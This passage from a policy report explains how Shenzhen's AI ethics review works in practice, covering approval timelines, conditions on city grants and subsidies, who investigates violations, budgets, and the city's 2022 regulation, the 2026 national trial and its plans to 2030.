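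| 28 April | The department reports that four of the five panel members agree |
| 6 May | The committee gives final approval, and development can start |
| 5 June | Last day for the company to register the project |
| 6 November | Latest normal date for the first follow-up review, counting from approval |

The committee should easily decide that the vehicle is on the list, because it drives itself and could hit a pedestrian. The first opinion will be harder, because the panel will check how well the committee has assessed the dangers. If the committee had looked only at simulated drives in good weather, the panel could reasonably object that it had not considered heavy rain or a lost connection to the operator.

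Under Article 34, a permit to test on public roads would replace the panel only if ethics compliance were a condition of the permit or part of the supervision that comes with it. Even then, if the company could get the permit only after building the system, it would face the same timing question as an app developer.

In this example, the final approval comes 66 days after the first application. It could easily take longer, because the rules set no deadline for the company to prepare its application for re-review or for the committee to act on the panel's answer. They also do not make clear whether the first opinion meets the committee's own 30-day deadline. To be safe, the committee should extend that deadline in March, when it finds that the project is on the list.

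In September, the company decides that one operator could watch fifty vehicles instead of ten. The project leader must report this to the committee promptly, not wait for the follow-up review in November. An operator watching fifty vehicles has much less time to notice a problem with any one of them, so the committee would probably find that the risks had changed significantly. The company would then have to go through both reviews again before making the change. Unless the committee suspends the project, the company can meanwhile keep testing with ten vehicles per operator, as the committee approved in May.

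## City funding, enforcement and the evidence from AI work

Under the published national rules, most Shenzhen companies depend on a provincial panel for re-review, but the city decides who gets city research money. The 2024 city plan requires the Bureau to attach ethics conditions to that money. A company that never applies for a city grant avoids these conditions but is still subject to the national rules.

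### Conditions on the Bureau's grants

The plan requires ethics oversight at every stage of city science projects. Oversight starts when officials draft the call for proposals and continues through application, expert assessment, approval, the research itself, final acceptance and any later evaluation. At final acceptance, officials check that the researchers delivered what they promised.

Before the Bureau approves a project in a key field such as AI, life science or medicine, the project leader and the organisation must both sign an ethics commitment (科技伦理承诺书). The same applies to projects in any field that could threaten society or the environment, for instance by creating biosecurity or information security risks. The plan ties this duty to Guangdong's provincial rules, so the details depend partly on them.

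An applicant can sign the commitment with very little effort. The plan does not require the application to include an ethics committee's approval, so the Bureau could fund a project that no committee has yet examined. The commitment is still useful later, because a project leader who skips the review can hardly claim not to have known the rules.

The toughest condition is what the plan calls a "one-vote veto" (一票否决). The city must reject applicants who have violated ethics requirements, however good their proposals are. The veto also covers science prizes and honorary titles. The Bureau's 2026 budget includes 71 million yuan for up to 102 prizes.

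The plan does not specify how long a past violation counts against an applicant, or whether one researcher's violation blocks only that person or the whole organisation. Blocking the whole organisation would be drastic for a university with hundreds of research teams, and officials might hesitate to record a violation if it had that effect.

Two bodies under the Bureau do much of the daily checking. The Shenzhen Natural Science Foundation Committee organises expert assessments and manages the basic research projects it funds. A promotion centre (深圳市新质生产力科技促进中心) monitors the city's other science projects and handles their final acceptance. Oversight at every stage therefore requires both to look for ethics problems, but their performance targets in the budget do not mention ethics.

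### A budget of ten billion yuan

The Bureau's budget for 2026 is 10.008 billion yuan, 12% more than the initial budget for 2025. About 5.31 billion yuan goes to laboratories, research institutes and other platforms, 2.84 billion to applied research and development, and 666 million to basic research. The budget does not show how much of this pays for AI.

The large share for laboratories and institutes makes the signed commitment harder to apply. A laboratory grant may support dozens of studies over several years, including some that nobody has thought of when the laboratory signs. The plan does not specify whether each study needs its own commitment. Either way, the laboratory's ethics committee would have to catch problems in the later studies.

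Ethics review does not appear in any of the spending lines, or in the Bureau's stated duties and yearly goals. This is only weak evidence that the Bureau is inactive. Organisations pay for their own committees, so most of the cost of ethics review would never appear in a city budget, and the officials who read commitments or look into complaints are already on the payroll.

Any other costs could come out of a general line of 13.88 million yuan, which covers the supervision and integrity division along with the other divisions. Its targets include checks on running projects, special audits and the recovery of grant money. The checks could include ethics inspections, but the budget doesn't show whether the Bureau has carried any out. The budget also leaves out classified projects.

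### The industry bureau's subsidies

The industry and information technology bureau, which leads on the AI industry, sets its own ethics conditions in its rules for AI subsidies. The rules run from 1 May 2026 to 30 June 2027, and the bureau's yearly calls for applications must follow them. If a project touches an ethically sensitive area or carries technology-security risks, the applicant and any partners in a joint application must comply with national law and ethics policy and submit "relevant materials".

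The rules do not list these materials, but they would presumably include an ethics committee's approval and the result of any re-review. The rules also don't define a sensitive area, so the applicant is the first to judge whether a project falls in one, as under the national rules.

The scheme's main weakness is timing, because all ten types of support pay for work after it is done. A company can receive up to 10 million yuan for a leading AI application it has already built, or up to 3 million yuan for robots it has already sold. If the work never went through ethics review, the bureau can refuse to pay, but by then the product may be in thousands of homes. The conditions can still influence a company that plans to apply, because it knows from the start that it may need the review documents.

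Before paying a subsidy, the bureau publishes the recipient's name, the project's title and the proposed amount for five working days. Anyone can object, and the bureau must then investigate. The notice does not have to include ethics papers, so an objector would have to learn about an ethics problem some other way. If a company obtained a subsidy improperly, the bureau must cancel it and recover the money with interest.

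### Who investigates a violation

Violations include starting work without a required approval, going beyond what the committee approved, and forging an approval. Who investigates them depends on who funded the research and who is suspected. The first two rows and the last row of the table come from the 2024 city plan, and the other two come from Article 49 of the 2023 Measures.

| Case | Who investigates |
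|---|---|
| City science project | The Bureau |
| Research paid for with other city money | The department in charge of that money |
| Other research, where a member of staff is under suspicion | The organisation itself |
| The organisation or its head is under suspicion | Its superior body or, if it has none, the provincial science department |
| Major violation in a particular field | The department that supervises the field can investigate independently |

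An engineer at the invented company that makes a talking bedside speaker trains a new model on customers' recordings without the committee's approval. The Bureau investigates if a Bureau grant pays for the work, but the company investigates its own engineer if it pays for the work itself.

If the chief executive ordered the training, the company can't credibly investigate itself. A private company usually has no superior body, so the case goes to Guangdong's science department. The city plan would also let the supervising department in Shenzhen open its own investigation into a major violation, but it doesn't define "major" or explain how the city and the province would divide the work.

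Internal investigations have the same problem as internal ethics committees, since the company may lose money if it finds a violation. The city plan tries to counter this by telling researchers to report violations on their own initiative. It also tells the supervising departments to inspect work on site and to explore a system of closer supervision for riskier work, and it names intelligent robots among the industries concerned. But it does not protect employees who report their employers.

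Sanctions range from an order to correct the problem to an order to stop the research. Those responsible can also lose their grant money, prizes, honours or professional qualifications, and the authorities can bar them from publicly funded research for a period that the plan does not specify. Under the 2023 Measures, offenders may also have to pay for damage they cause, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

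Several of these sanctions hardly affect a company funded by sales and investment. It has no grant to repay and may not care about a ban on new ones. An order to stop the work would hurt it, but officials need a basis in law or regulation to issue one, and the city plan, as an instruction to officials, cannot by itself provide that. The plan sets no deadline but calls for writing ethics supervision and penalties into the city's laws on innovation and industry, which suggests that its drafters thought the existing laws were not enough.

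### Evidence from companies

These rules are much easier to document than their effect on AI companies. The 2024 city plan, the Bureau's 2026 budget and the industry bureau's subsidy rules don't count registered AI ethics committees, completed re-reviews or punished violations in Shenzhen, though such documents wouldn't be expected to. Better sources would be the national registration platform, the yearly reports that organisations enter there, and the summaries that city departments send to the Bureau each January.

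Published penalties would also be useful evidence. Under the city plan, supervising departments are supposed to use typical cases as warnings, so if they follow it, there should be some public record of enforcement. A lack of published cases would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies obey the rules, that nobody checks, or that companies handle violations internally.

A company's announced AI ethics committee may not qualify as a committee under the 2023 Measures. Companies can create such bodies voluntarily, to advise managers or reassure customers, and give them any name they like. A voluntary body with only four members, all executives, and no power to stop a project would not qualify.

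A voluntary body can become a registered committee if the company changes its membership and working rules. The date the body was first announced therefore doesn't show whether it is registered now, even if that date was before the 2023 Measures took effect. A registration record is better evidence, but it shows only that the committee exists. To judge whether the committee makes any difference, an outsider would need to know how many projects it examined, how many it sent back for changes and whether it ever refused one.

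Shenzhen's AI action plan of March 2025, reproduced by the technology news site Laoyaoba, set a target of more than 3,000 AI companies by 2026. Not all AI companies do sensitive research, and small ones can use outside reviewers. But if only one in ten needed its own committee, the city would need about 300 committees of at least seven members each, or at least 2,100 seats in all. The plan offers companies guidance on filing large models with the authorities and encourages them to think about compliance, but it does not mention ethics review.

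### The AI ethics committee in the 2022 regulation

Shenzhen had planned a different kind of ethics committee before the national review rules existed. On 30 August 2022 the standing committee of the city's People's Congress passed a regulation on promoting the AI industry, *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), which took effect on 1 November. The South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China’s artificial intelligence hub with special guideline* (2022) reported that it was China's first local regulation devoted to boosting AI and that it established an ethics committee to draw up safety guidelines.

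Such a committee would serve the whole city and write general guidance. It would not replace companies' own committees, but its guidance could help them a great deal because the national rules set no thresholds for passing review.

Whether the city ever formed this AI committee is unconfirmed. The 2024 city plan does not mention it, but provides for an expert committee to advise on ethics in all of science and technology. The city may have decided that one advisory body was enough, or the AI committee may exist separately. The plan could not have abolished the AI committee, because an instruction from the city government's general office cannot repeal a regulation passed by the People's Congress.

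The regulation also helps explain the industry bureau's strong position in AI. Article 6, in CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen*, makes that bureau the main department for the AI industry and gives it responsibility for supervising the industry's development. The department for science and innovation, now the Bureau, appears only in a long list of departments with supporting duties. Article 10 directs city departments to supervise AI in an "inclusive and prudent" way and to vary their supervision by category and level of risk. The 2024 city plan later took a similar approach to ethics.

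### The national trial of 2026

The national trial of AI ethics review could provide the first detailed evidence of how the new rules work in practice. The industry ministry issued the trial notice on 9 May 2026 and gave provinces until 20 May to nominate their cities and submit plans, according to SESEC. The ministry was to check progress every month until the trial ended on 30 November.

The trial's most important target was for provincial authorities to establish a procedure for expert re-review and carry out at least three such reviews of high-risk AI work. The ministry planned to use the results when updating the re-review list, which could eventually clarify terms such as "highly autonomous". Participating cities were also to assess real AI projects using existing guidelines on ethics risk and generative AI, and to try out certification of companies' systems for managing AI ethics.

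Guangdong's participation in the trial is inferred from the fact that Shenzhen is building a national AI pilot zone. The province could nominate only one or two cities, and Guangzhou, its capital, was another obvious choice. There is no confirmation that Shenzhen was selected or did any work under the trial.

If Guangdong met the target, its officials held at least three expert reviews by the end of November. Shenzhen companies could learn useful details from even one published case, such as which provincial department convened the panel and how it interpreted the list. The cities must now submit summary reports. The best-performing regions will receive publicity, favourable policies and funding, so local officials have a reason to stress their successes. A report that described a refused project, or a company that had wrongly decided it needed no review, would be more convincing than a count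 of meetings.

### Commitments up to 2030

Ethics has a small place in the city's plan for 2026 to 2030, *深圳市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), which the People's Congress approved on 11 February 2026. In a passage on making research more international, the city promises to strengthen the rule of law, ethics, integrity and safety in science. The passage does not mention committees, re-review or inspections. None of the plan's 22 main indicators measures ethics governance, although they include research spending and patents.

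The chapter on public safety is more specific about AI. The city will explore different levels of supervision for different kinds of AI, and it wants to curb algorithmic discrimination, products designed to be addictive and "information cocoons", in which people see only what already interests them. It also wants to develop AI safety technology faster, including technology related to ethics. These aims overlap with what an ethics committee checks, but the city could pursue them through other kinds of regulation.

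Other parts of the plan promise lighter regulation. The city will explore "sandbox" supervision for drones, AI, robots and connected vehicles, which usually means letting companies test new products under special rules while officials watch. It will also improve its lists of minor offences that go unpunished and its protection for people whose attempts at innovation fail. These measures do not remove the duty to obtain ethics approval, but they could affect enforcement if, for example, officials treated a company's failure to register its ethics committee as a minor offence.

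The plan also promotes products that may need expert re-review. It encourages companies to develop products that offer companionship and respond to people's emotions, and it supports exoskeletons, brain-computer interfaces and advanced driving systems. The 2025 action plan goes further on cars and aims to master level 4 automation, at which a car drives itself without human help under defined conditions. If the city succeeds, many more ethics committees will have to decide whether their companies' products are on the re-review list.
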